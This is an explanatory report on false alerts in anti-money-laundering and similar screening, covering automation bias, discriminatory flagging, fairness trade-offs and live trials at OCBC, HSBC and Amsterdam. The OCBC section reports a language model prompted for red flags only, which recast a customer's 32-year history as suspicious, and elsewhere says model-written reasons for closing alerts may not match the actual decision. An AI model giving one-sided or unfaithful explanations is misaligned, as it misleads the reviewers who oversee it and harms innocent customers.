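In medicine, the usual measure of alert fatigue is the share of warnings that doctors override. A high share doesn't prove that anyone is tired or careless, because if 96% of a bank's alerts are false, a perfect analyst will dismiss 96% of them. Better evidence of fatigue would be staff dismissing a larger share of correct alerts as false ones accumulate.

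*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experiments have found a "cry wolf" effect, in which operators start to ignore alarms after many false ones. Their own experiment is more reassuring. They tested professional airport screeners with software that marked possible explosives on X-ray images, and analysed the results of 99 of them. The software caught 75% of the bombs, and 48 of its 80 alarms were correct. The screeners followed the correct alarms much more often than the wrong ones, and they found at least 90% of the bombs, including most of those the software had missed.

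However, people have good reason to look at each alarm when 60% of them are right. The result doesn't show how the same screeners would behave if 96% of the alarms were false, as in a bank.

In the experiment, the software sometimes marked a harmless object in a bag that had a knife somewhere else. Screeners who received these misplaced alarms had a miss rate for knives roughly 8 percentage points higher than those whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. Similarly, an analyst reviewing a financial alert might conclude that a customer's large transfer was an inheritance and close the case without noticing a series of small payments that no rule had flagged.

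Long sessions alone seem to matter less than one might expect. In Buser's laboratory experiment, screeners who worked for an hour without a break detected threats just as well as those who rested every 20 minutes, although they reported more distress. In a four-month trial at a working airport, detection fell during a session only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. If the same is true of bank staff, limiting how many alerts each person must clear per hour would help more than adding breaks.

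People also dismiss correct alerts for reasons other than fatigue. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. An AI system had correctly flagged 13 of them, but the radiologists overruled it. The lesions were mostly small or subtle, so the radiologists may have looked carefully and still been wrong.

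There are almost no measurements from anti-money-laundering (AML) work, and most published figures on analysts' fatigue come from companies that sell a remedy. The largest independent survey covered 1,497 AML practitioners, who could choose which of five short online polls to answer. Asked what most influences the quality of a risk assessment, 54% of 344 respondents chose their organisation's policy. On another question, 72% of 490 respondents said that recognising standard warning signs was the most useful basis for suspecting a customer. In follow-up interviews, some practitioners said that fear of repercussions discouraged them from using their own judgment.

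These opinions suggest a weakness in human review. If analysts judge an alert by the same warning signs that the bank used to write its rules, they will tend to repeat the software's mistakes. However, the opinions come from volunteers on LinkedIn and don't measure how often anyone makes a mistake.

### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can make people act on wrong advice or overlook a problem that the machine failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the decision.

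In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
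|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong; a real product with that error rate might soon lose its users' trust.

Other experiments have found much less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the outcome and were paid to finish quickly. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. This suggests that a bank's investigators would resist bad advice better than online workers, though the mammogram experiment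 shows that experts can still follow it.

#### Advice from language models

Language models can give reasons for their answers. This might make the problem worse, because the reasons for a wrong answer can be persuasive, or better, because a reviewer can check them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and a scan. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

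| Format of the advice | Accuracy of the model's first answer | Gain over radiologists working alone | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It seems the radiologists could use the reasoning to spot some of the model's errors, but a ranked list of plausible diagnoses, the format closest to normal medical practice, led them to accept far more wrong answers.

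Part of the gain came from the advice itself, which was correct more often in the step-by-step format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The last column of the table also overstates deference, because some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the advice. Every patient had a condition to diagnose, so the experiment can't show whether a written rationale would make reviewers accuse more innocent people.

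The debt-case researchers tested a tool closer to what a bank might use. It gives a recommendation on each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the court documents. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it reduced errors by up to 62%. Worledge and colleagues regard this as a conservative test because the students had more time than court staff do. But time pressure could increase or reduce the benefit, since a busy attorney has more to gain from a tool that finds the right page but less time to notice when it has picked the wrong one.

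The result may not carry over to money laundering, because the documents in a debt case are supposed to contain everything needed to decide it. In a laundering case, an analyst can confirm in seconds that $55,000 left the nurse's account, but the file doesn't show whether the money was an inheritance. This difference matters because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to check. The paper also describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

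Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer and more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received help from a language model before seeing patients. The researchers then trained software to distinguish those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without the help. It did little better than chance, so the doctors were evidently not copying the model wholesale. They could still have deferred to it in the few cases where it was wrong, and a comparison of all the notes might not reveal that.

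### How reviewer errors combine with machine errors

Machine triage can therefore make human review better or worse. It closes most of the false alerts, so a larger share of the alerts left for reviewers is real, which should make them less inclined to dismiss everything. But reviewers may also defer to the machine's assessment.

The table compares these effects in the running example. The first system flags 504,450 people, of whom 4,500 are launderers. Suppose staff review all of them with the same error rates as the radiologists in normal work, missing 30% of real cases and passing on 20% of innocent people. In the other rows, a language model reviews the flags first, with the error rates assumed earlier for a second stage. Staff then receive 4,050 launderers and about 25,000 innocent people, a base rate of 14%.

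| Arrangement | Real cases staff miss | Innocent people staff pass on | Launderers reported | Innocent people reported | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff alone | 30% | 20% | 3,150 | 99,990 | 3% |
| Model first, staff unchanged | 30% | 20% | 2,835 | 5,000 | 36% |
| Model first, staff more alert | 12% | 27% | 3,564 | 6,750 | 35% |
| Model first, staff usually agree with it | 5% | 70% | 3,848 | 17,500 | 18% |

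The "more alert" row uses the radiologists' error rates from the test session, and the last row uses a guess at the error rates under strong automation bias. All four rows assume that staff can clear the innocent people flagged by the software as easily as other innocent people, which is optimistic.

In every case, adding the model greatly reduces the number of innocent people reported. It also catches more launderers, but only if the staff miss fewer than 22% of those they receive, instead of 30%, because the model misses 450 launderers before anyone sees them. The mammogram study suggests this is possible, but it compared base rates of 1% and 50%, and the improvement at 14% would probably be smaller.

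Staff who usually agree with the model report the most launderers, because the model is right about the launderers it escalates. But these reviewers clear only 7,500 of the 25,000 innocent people the model wrongly escalated, while attentive reviewers clear 18,250. A bank that judged reviewers only by how many launderers they reported would conclude that the deferential ones were its best.

The alerts that the model closes are harder to supervise. There are about 475,000 of them, including the 450 launderers the model missed, or roughly one in 1,050. At base rates below 0.1%, the game players found only 27% of their targets. If bank staff found the same share, rereading every closed alert would recover about 120 of the 450. They might do worse if they could read the model's reasons for closing each case.

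## Surveys, audits and court cases about people wrongly flagged

In the last example, every combination of software and staff still reported at least about 5,000 innocent people. A bank seldom learns how a report affects the customer, so most evidence of harm comes from surveys, audits and court cases. This evidence shows how a wrong flag can harm someone and that some groups attract more suspicion than others, but it is a much weaker basis for estimating how many people are harmed.

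### The Dutch audit

The fullest evidence on money-laundering checks comes from the Netherlands. Banks there filed nearly 250,000 reports of unusual transactions in 2020 and more than 530,000 in 2024, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026). ING and ABN AMRO, two of the largest banks, had paid hundreds of millions of euros to settle with prosecutors over lax controls, and the central bank had put others through long programmes to correct their failings. Dutch banks must also report transactions that are merely unusual, which is a lower bar than in other European countries and will apply until new EU rules take effect in 2027.

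The eight banks in the audit employed the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time staff on this work in 2024, at a cost of about €1.6 billion. The national financial intelligence unit had the equivalent of 64, or one for about every 8,000 bank reports, and it did not know which reports it had dealt with. The court concluded that the results of these checks are largely unknown and that the checks have serious consequences for some customers.

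The court's full report, *Onderzoek naar de anti-witwasaanpak in de bankensector* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), compares three groups of customers. The auditors chose hospitality businesses as one group because they handle so much cash. Of the 149 they spoke to, 70% said they had no experience of bank checks, and those whose banks had asked about cash said a short spoken explanation was enough. Of 75 former politicians and judges, for whom the law requires extra checks, about 90% said their bank had checked them, and 60% said it had checked their relatives too.

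Catholic and Protestant churches had mostly had their worst trouble with banks some years earlier, but mosques still received frequent questions, including about domestic payments, and migrant churches struggled to open accounts at all. Cash alone is a poor explanation, since restaurants also handle a lot of it and, at least in the Netherlands, may have less trouble with their banks than mosques do.

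These are customers' own accounts, and the auditors didn't examine the banks, so they couldn't compare the questions with the banks' reasons for asking them. Politicians with a grievance may also have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire.

The auditors also read reports that the eight banks had filed in 2023, evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory. Of the 217 reports of suspected money laundering they checked, 61.8% concerned someone with a foreign-sounding surname, which is out of proportion to the number of people with a migrant background in the country. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 68%. If a quarter of bank customers had such surnames, those customers would be about five times as likely as others to be reported.

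This difference doesn't prove that the banks discriminated. Sanctions and official lists of high-risk countries lead banks to look more closely at some nationalities, and migrant workers may more often be victims of exploitation, which can show up in their bank accounts. The auditors could not establish whether such reasons explained the whole difference. They also didn't know how many of the flagged people were innocent, or whether it was software or staff that first flagged them.

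The reports are state secrets, so the auditors wrote fictional ones modelled on them. In one, a customer deposits €19,000 in cash and says it came from wedding guests. The bank accepts that cash gifts are customary in his culture, but reports him because it cannot rule out money laundering. In another, a woman receives €153 from relatives towards a sister's operation in Iraq. She stops answering the bank's questions, and it closes her account. A bank can almost never rule out money laundering, so a reviewer who applied that standard consistently would report nearly everyone the software flagged.

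Dutch law allows a neutral rule to burden one group more than others if it serves a legitimate aim. The auditors accept that the checks could justify such a difference if they were shown to work and were aimed at real risks. But nobody has shown that the Dutch checks work, so the auditors consider part of the justification missing. The banks can reasonably argue that the law and their supervisor required them to check customers strictly, which may excuse the banks but doesn't show that the checks work.

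### Complaints, apologies and surveys of customers

The clearest findings against a particular bank concern ING. In July 2024 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which rules on discrimination complaints, found in favour of two ING customers. According to DutchNews.nl's *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names* (2024), the bank had blocked one customer's €100 transfer because the recipient had an Arabic name, and another's payments because her husband had a foreign name. The two rulings don't show how often this happened.

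ING (2025) apologised to customers in a letter after an internal assessment found that the discrimination they experienced was mostly linked to ethnic background or nationality, and mostly arose during checks that the law requires. ING accepted that the fault often lay in how it carried out these checks. It apologised for asking for information it already had, for a distrustful tone, and for overlooking customs such as the use of cash at religious holidays. The letter contains no figures and is more about how ING questions customers than how it selects them.

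Complaints are a poor guide to how common discrimination by banks is. *Countering discrimination by banks in Wwft-compliance*, a 2024 survey by the Dutch central bank (DNB), covered 25 banks that together serve 98% of Dutch retail and small-business customers. More than half had received no complaints of discrimination, and at the others these made up less than 1% of all complaints. But customers cannot know whether their bank asks other people the same questions. In a 2024 self-assessment by the Dutch banking association (NVB), every participating bank acknowledged it might not recognise all the signs of discrimination.

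The central bank asked about policies and did not test whether discrimination had occurred. Only a few banks mentioned the risk of indirect discrimination, in which a criterion that looks neutral disadvantages a particular group. In a follow-up survey, DNB (2025) found that banks had made progress but could still do more about this risk in particular.

Surveys of customers reach people who never complained. In the Dutch finance ministry's follow-up survey, *Ervaren discriminatie bij dienstverlening door banken en betaalinstellingen* (Hollander and van Werkhooven, 2025), 6.5% of people who had dealt with a bank or payment company in the previous two years said they had experienced discrimination, and another 3.2% were unsure. DutchNews.nl's *Bank clients do experience discrimination* (2024) gave a slightly overstated figure, reporting the ministry's finding that one in ten people had experienced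 discrimination by a financial institution.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experienced discrimination | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Unsure | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Either, among people with a non-European migrant background | 21% | 16% |
| Either, among people with no migrant background | 6% | 5% |

The 2025 survey covered all dealings with banks, including mortgages, so it is only weak evidence about money-laundering alerts. Of the 201 people who reported or suspected discrimination, 45% thought their age had played a part and 39% their background or nationality. Only 13% connected it with the bank's questions about a payment. They numbered about 26, or 1% of those who had dealt with a bank, although excessive checking of some kind was the most common complaint. Customers may also mistake a lawful question for prejudice, or never learn that the software picked them out because of their name.

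Less evidence is available elsewhere. In the United States, the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, which studies American Muslims, reported in *Banking While Muslim* (2023) that 27% of Muslims had faced difficulties with a bank, a larger share than in the general public. A survey of this kind cannot distinguish difficulties caused by alerts from those caused by credit decisions or rude staff.

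Banks in Britain closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to data the Financial Conduct Authority released under freedom-of-information law. The data don't distinguish money mules from innocent customers, so the rise could mean that banks caught more criminals, became more cautious, or both.

### How software comes to flag one group more than another

Software can treat groups unequally even if nobody who built it intended to. The simplest way is through names. If a sanctions list contains one man and the software compares only first and last names, it flags every innocent customer who shares his name, whether there are five or 5,000. Names from Arabic, Russian or Chinese also have several spellings in Latin letters, so a bank must accept near matches to catch the listed man, and each extra spelling brings in more innocent people. Comparing dates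 of birth would clear most of them.

Lists of high-risk countries have a similar effect. DNB uses Senegal, which was on the EU's list at the time, to explain what the law allows. A bank must examine a transfer to Senegal more closely, whoever sends it, but it may not run extra checks on a customer who lives and works in the Netherlands merely because she is a Senegalese citizen. Many of the people who send money to Senegal have family there, so even the lawful rule mainly affects one group. It also covers ordinary family support. Ahmed Aboutaleb, then mayor of Rotterdam, said he had been "investigated down to my socks" after sending €9,000 for his uncle's angioplasty.

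Banks question mosques about domestic payments, and country lists cannot explain why. In the mortgage test, several language models mistook domestic transfers from people with foreign names for foreign ones. A model that made this mistake would extend the problem to customers who have no dealings abroad.

#### Labels that carry the bias forward

Software that learns from past decisions also learns the effects of pressure on the people who made them. DNB's *Proportionality in perspective* (2026), a survey of five banks, found that internal controllers pay more attention to customers staff wrongly rated as low-risk than to those they rated too high, so a high rating is the safe choice for an analyst. In one illustration, an analyst raises a restaurant's rating only because it takes in cash, forgetting that this is normal for restaurants.

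Deadlines can also affect the labels a model learns from. The Dutch auditors found that banks sometimes filed an unusual number of reports within a few days. At one large bank, the reports from these periods were noticeably worse and relied on standard wording. The auditors suspected that the cause was deadlines agreed with the central bank. A model trained on those reports would treat them all as examples of suspicious behaviour.

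The table shows how such labels can hide unequal treatment. Two groups have the same number of alerts and the same number of launderers. The staff report all the launderers, but they also report some innocent people, and do so more readily in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Launderers | 40 | 40 |
| Innocent people reported | 20 | 60 |
| Share of innocent people reported | 2.1% | 6.3% |
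| Share of alerts labelled "reported" | 6% | 10% |

A model that copies the staff's decisions will report innocent people in group B three times as often as those in group A. But a fairness test that treats those decisions as correct will find no errors in either group. The test will even seem to confirm that group B is riskier, because 10% of group B's alerts carry the label, compared with 6% of group A's. If the bank then watches group B more closely, it will probably find more to report.

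#### People with more data get more false alerts

Some people also leave more records than others, or live where the authorities collect more. In the system Pollanen analyses, which has a threshold of 15 matches, an innocent person who averages five matches has a 0.02% chance of a false alert. Someone who averages ten, perhaps because she lives among more cameras and sends money abroad every month, has a chance of about 8%, which is roughly 370 times as high. If one innocent person in 20 averaged ten matches and the rest averaged five, the group averaging ten would receive 95% of the false alerts.

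The gap is so large because 15 matches is extreme for the first person but only moderately high for the second. Pollanen's own, milder example has two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, with an average of 0.5 matches per person in the first and two in the second. At a threshold of three matches, the system falsely flags about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second, or 23 times as many. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce the total number of false flags but increase the ratio between the neighbourhoods. In an illustration based on US census data, a group that made up 2% of the population received 17% of the false alerts at a threshold of eight.

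Pollanen concludes that only equal surveillance can produce equal outcomes. That holds if everyone faces the same threshold, but a system could compare each person with what is normal for people with a similar amount of data. In the first example, raising the threshold to 23 for the person who averages ten matches would cut her chance of a false alert to about 0.03%, close to that of the person who averages five. But the agency would need to know each person's exposure, and the higher threshold might let more criminals with a lot of data go undetected.

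### Equal error rates or equal precision

An institution that wants to treat groups equally has to choose which measure to equalise. The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated about 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23% of the white ones. The developer replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups, because black and white defendants rated as higher-risk reoffended at similar rates. Both claims could be true, because ProPublica's figures covered defendants who did not reoffend, while the developer's covered everyone rated as higher-risk.

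Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed why such conflicts are usually unavoidable in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Her result follows from the earlier formula relating the false-positive rate to sensitivity, precision and the odds before the flag. If two groups have the same sensitivity and precision, but real cases are more common in one of them, the odds before the flag differ, so the false-positive rates must differ too. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, a risk score cannot meet three conditions at once: a given score means the same probability in every group, innocent people have the same average score in every group, and guilty people have the same average score in every group.

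Suppose two groups have a million members each, with 100 money launderers in the first and 200 in the second. Software catches 90% of the launderers in both.

| What the bank makes equal | Group | Correct flags | False flags | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Error rates | First | 90 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.9% |
| Error rates | Second | 180 | 9,998 | 1% | 1.8% |
| Precision | First | 90 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.9% |
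| Precision | Second | 180 | 19,998 | 2% | 0.9% |

If error rates are equal, innocent people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but a flag is twice as likely to be right in the second group. If precision is equal, a flag is equally likely to be right in either group, but innocent people in the second group are twice as likely to be flagged. Innocent customers have good reason to prefer equal error rates, while an investigator who has to treat all flags alike might prefer equal precision.

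A bank cannot simply cite this theorem to excuse unequal results, because nobody knows how common money laundering is in each group. But it can estimate how much its false-positive rates differ between groups without knowing who the launderers are. When laundering is rare, nearly everyone in a group is innocent, so the share of the group that the software flags is almost the same as its false-positive rate. In the running example, the software flags 1.009% of everyone and 1% of innocent people. If a bank flagged one group five times as often as another and claimed equal sensitivity and precision for both, laundering would have to be about five times as common in the first group for that claim to be true. The bank could then be asked for evidence of that difference.

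The comparison requires records of who belongs to which group. Many banks have no data on ethnicity, and surnames are a crude substitute. Correcting a disparity is harder than measuring it, as the city of Amsterdam found when it piloted a model to detect welfare fraud.

### Three cases

TransUnion, an American credit-reporting company, sold lenders a service that checked consumers against the government's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other banned people. The service compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report listed him as a possible match. His wife bought the car instead, and he cancelled a holiday abroad. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

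In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that most of the 8,185 people in the case could not sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent false alerts about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court held that this had harmed them. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but no business had seen it during the period in question. The Court compared an unseen alert to a defamatory letter that someone writes and then leaves in a desk drawer. By that reasoning, people who are flagged only in a system's internal records may be unable to sue for damages in federal court, even if the flag is plainly wrong. The total of 8,185 understates how many people had false alerts, since it covers only those who had asked for their files within about seven months.

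Michigan went further by letting software decide who had committed fraud. In 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and those of their employers. It could make errors by spreading a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, which made someone who had worked for only part of it seem to have hidden income. The system sent a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

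MiDAS is unusually informative because the state later rechecked its fraud findings. About 85% of the 40,195 findings the system made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff took some part. Staff involvement may have reduced errors, but the two sets of cases probably differed in other ways, and 44% is still a very high error rate for findings of fraud. The state stopped letting the system decide by itself in 2015, repaid about $21 million, and agreed to a further $20 million settlement in 2022.

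A precision of 15% would be quite good for a bank alert, since only about 4% of alerts at large American banks lead to a report. MiDAS was so harmful because a flag led directly to a penalty. A phone call to the worker or the employer would have cleared up many of the discrepancies at little cost.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and the reviewers were not told why an application had scored high. Officials often reclaimed a family's entire benefit over small mistakes. Tens of thousands of parents were wrongly told to repay benefits, many of them tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes or jobs.

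The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The model caused only part of the harm. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, and the rule that a family could lose everything over a small mistake would have ruined people however the tax authority had chosen them. A more accurate model would have selected fewer innocent families, but the penalty for small mistakes would still have been far out of proportion.

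Such cases document the damage well, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. Lawyers and journalists look for the worst failures, and many wrongly flagged people never find out what happened to them. Systems that work well are also rarely challenged in court.

### How many false positives the public would accept

The Finnish survey by Wernick and colleagues found that the public would tolerate many false positives, contrary to what cases like these might suggest. They asked 1,550 adults about a scenario in which software flags some of 200 passengers before a journey. The police then check the flagged passengers' personal information and find up to four criminals and between one and 30 innocent people. Each respondent saw one random combination of these numbers and chose between catching criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers'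 privacy, even if the police received fewer alerts.

If someone who saw ten false alarms chose to catch criminals, the researchers inferred that she would accept more than ten, or fewer if she chose privacy. From all the answers, they estimated that the two concerns balanced at 25.8 false alarms out of 200 for air travel, a false-positive rate of 12.9%, and 22.1 for ferries, or 11.1%. The paper's introduction gives 14.7% and 9.7%, but according to its detailed results, these are the figures for women asked about flights and men asked about ferries.

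The EU's passenger screening flagged 0.59% of travellers in 2019, about one-twentieth of the rate the Finns seemed willing to accept. The researchers calculate that a rate near their estimate for air travel would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU.

People may not really accept as many false alarms as the survey suggests. The estimate for women asked about flights was 29.4, but no respondent saw more than 30 false alarms, so the estimate depends partly on the statistical model's assumptions about higher numbers. The number of criminals caught also made no measurable difference to the answers. Someone weighing benefits against harms should care whether the police caught four criminals or none, so respondents may have been expressing their general trust in the police, which is high in Finland. The difference between planes and ferries is more reliable than either figure,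 because the researchers assigned the two versions at random.

The scenario was also mild. The police corrected every false alarm, whereas real reviewers miss some, and checking someone's records does less harm than closing their account. Most respondents could reasonably expect the false alarms to affect other people. Only 2.1% of them, about 33 people, said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland, which is too few to show whether the people most likely to be flagged would be as tolerant.

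## Pilots, parallel runs and random checks in live systems

A live trial can reveal harm sooner than surveys and court cases, which usually reveal it only after a system has been in use for years. It tests the system at the real base rate, on people as they behave now, and with reviewers who have a queue to clear. A test on past cases can't fully reproduce these conditions.

### Four kinds of live trial

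The table describes four kinds of trial for a bank that wants to replace its monitoring software.

| Trial | What the bank does | What it learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run | The new system scores live cases, but its output triggers no action against anyone | How many people the system would flag, and how many of them deserve it if staff look into them | How reviewers behave when they rely on the output |
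| Limited pilot | Staff act on the output for a few months or in one branch | The real workload, and how staff use the output | Whether any change came from the system or from something else |
| Randomised comparison | A lottery assigns each case to the old or the new system | How much of the difference the new system caused | Which cases both systems miss |
| Random check | Staff investigate a random sample of people whom nothing has flagged | Roughly how many real cases the system misses | Which cases the investigators miss too |

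If criminals recruited more money mules before Christmas, a bank that switched systems in December would credit the new system with the extra cases. A randomised comparison would avoid this error because the increase would affect both systems. None of the banks and agencies below reported such a comparison.

A random check is the most direct remedy for selective labels, but it means investigating people who have given no cause for suspicion.

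### A money-mule detector that explains its alerts

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a live system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. A conventional model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and analysts have time to review about 100 of them. For each alert, software picks out the ten facts that most affected the score, and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, turns them into a list of red flags. The paper compares the system's first month, with three analysts, to the bank's old rules.

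| | Old rules | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts in a month | 211 | 302 |
| Share confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alerts | about 82 | about 33 |

The analysts confirmed about twice as many mules and handled fewer than half as many false alerts. But the 89% isn't comparable with the roughly 4% of alerts that lead to a report at large US banks. OCBC's analysts see only the top 0.4% of scored cases, and even the old rules were right 61% of the time.

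The conventional model chose all the alerts, so the gain is also not evidence that language models can sort them. The language model may have helped by writing explanations. Analysts said these reduced the effort of a first look, whereas they had found the earlier version, which explained each score with a chart, slow to use.

The bank didn't randomise anything, so mules may have been more active that month. The new system may also have cleared a backlog of mules the rules had missed for months, which it could do only once.

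A bigger problem is that an alert counted as correct if an analyst confirmed it, and the analysts had read the language model's red flags. The prompt called for suspicious patterns that explain the score, but not for innocent explanations. In one example, the model wrote that the customer had "been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and that someone might be using established accounts for crime. Most people would count a long history in a customer's favour. The analyst confirmed this customer as a mule, perhaps rightly, but a model that can make 32 years of history sound suspicious could probably make our nurse sound suspicious too. The bank compared three language models on 20 alerts before choosing one, but all 20 concerned confirmed mules, so the comparison doesn't show how the models describe innocent people.

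The bank could find out how much the explanations sway its analysts by showing the explanations for only a random half of the alerts. It could also check the analysts' verdicts against the police seizure orders it receives for some customers.

The paper gives a sensitivity of 82%, but only among cases that analysts had reviewed. Nobody knows how many mules were among the unreviewed cases. In a week with 25,000 scored cases, the analysts would review 100 and confirm 89 mules. The bank would then have found 78% of that week's mules if one in 1,000 of the unreviewed cases was a mule, but 26% if one in 100 was.

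Age affected the scores more than any other factor, with older customers scoring higher. The researchers suggest that criminals may find older people easier to recruit, but they don't report whether the system wrongly flags older people more often.

### Closing alerts and checking them afterwards

A bank that lets software close alerts can measure some of its mistakes more easily, because it has a list of every alert the software closed. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes a European bank that tested this in 2020 and 2021. The bank kept its 70 to 100 rules and had a model score the alerts from some of the simpler ones. The model closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and a separate team checked them. This cut the investigators' workload by about 20%, though that figure seems to exclude the checking team's time.

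The paper doesn't report how many mistakes the team found, which is the most important result of such a check. Suppose the model closes 20,000 alerts, and the team checks 1,000 of them at random and finds four that deserved a report. The bank could estimate that the model had wrongly closed about 80 of the 20,000. The true number would probably be higher, since the checkers know that the model had classed these alerts as harmless, and people tend to miss rare targets.

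The bank also tried leaving every alert open and showing investigators the model's risk rating. One investigator said that the rating "influences me quite a bit". Automatic closure avoided this because investigators never saw the scores, but it left only a score, without the written reason an investigator gives when closing an alert. When an auditor asked about an automatically closed alert, or an investigator needed it for a larger case, nobody could fully explain the decision. A language model could supply a written reason, but the audit of the Bitcoin system showed that such a reason may be unrelated to the decision.

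### HSBC and Google

HSBC and Google developed a monitoring system that uses machine learning to score each customer's risk, and the bank introduced it for UK retail customers in the second half of 2021. HSBC runs it every month on two years of UK records, covering 8 billion transactions in 63 million accounts, according to *HSBC*, a case study by the consultancy Celent (Katkov, 2023).

Google Cloud (2023) announced that HSBC was detecting two to four times as much "true positive risk", with over 60% fewer alerts. According to a footnote, "true positive risk" refers to the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) the bank filed. If the old rules had produced 1,000 alerts and 40 SARs, the new system would produce about 400 alerts and 80 to 160 SARs. The share of alerts that led to a report would rise from 4% to between 20% and 40%.

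HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* instead claims 60% fewer *false positives*. In the example above, false alerts would fall from 960 to between 240 and 320, a drop of 67–75%, so the two claims don't quite match. Neither company has published the counts needed to tell which is right.

The comparison behind these figures is more careful than OCBC's. May (2023), in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, explains that the bank compared the 12 months after launch with the 12 months before, allowed for seasonal changes, and left out the first month to keep a backlog of old cases from distorting the result. OCBC's result covers only the first month. But much else could have changed at HSBC over two years. In UK retail banking, the year before launch included long pandemic lockdowns, and the bank may also have become more willing to file reports.

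HSBC probably has better evidence that it hasn't published. Katkov reports that before each national launch, the bank tests the new system on local data and requires it to outperform the old one, but he gives no results.

All these figures come from HSBC or from Google, which sells the system to other banks. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) reports that an HSBC executive repeated at a 2025 conference that the bank was finding more than twice as many SARs as under its old rules, which is not independent confirmation. HSBC (2026) has since announced a broader partnership with Google Cloud, so both companies have a commercial interest in the system's reputation.

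### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam released far more information about a trial that failed. When someone there applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to refer the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to make this decision in place of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year.

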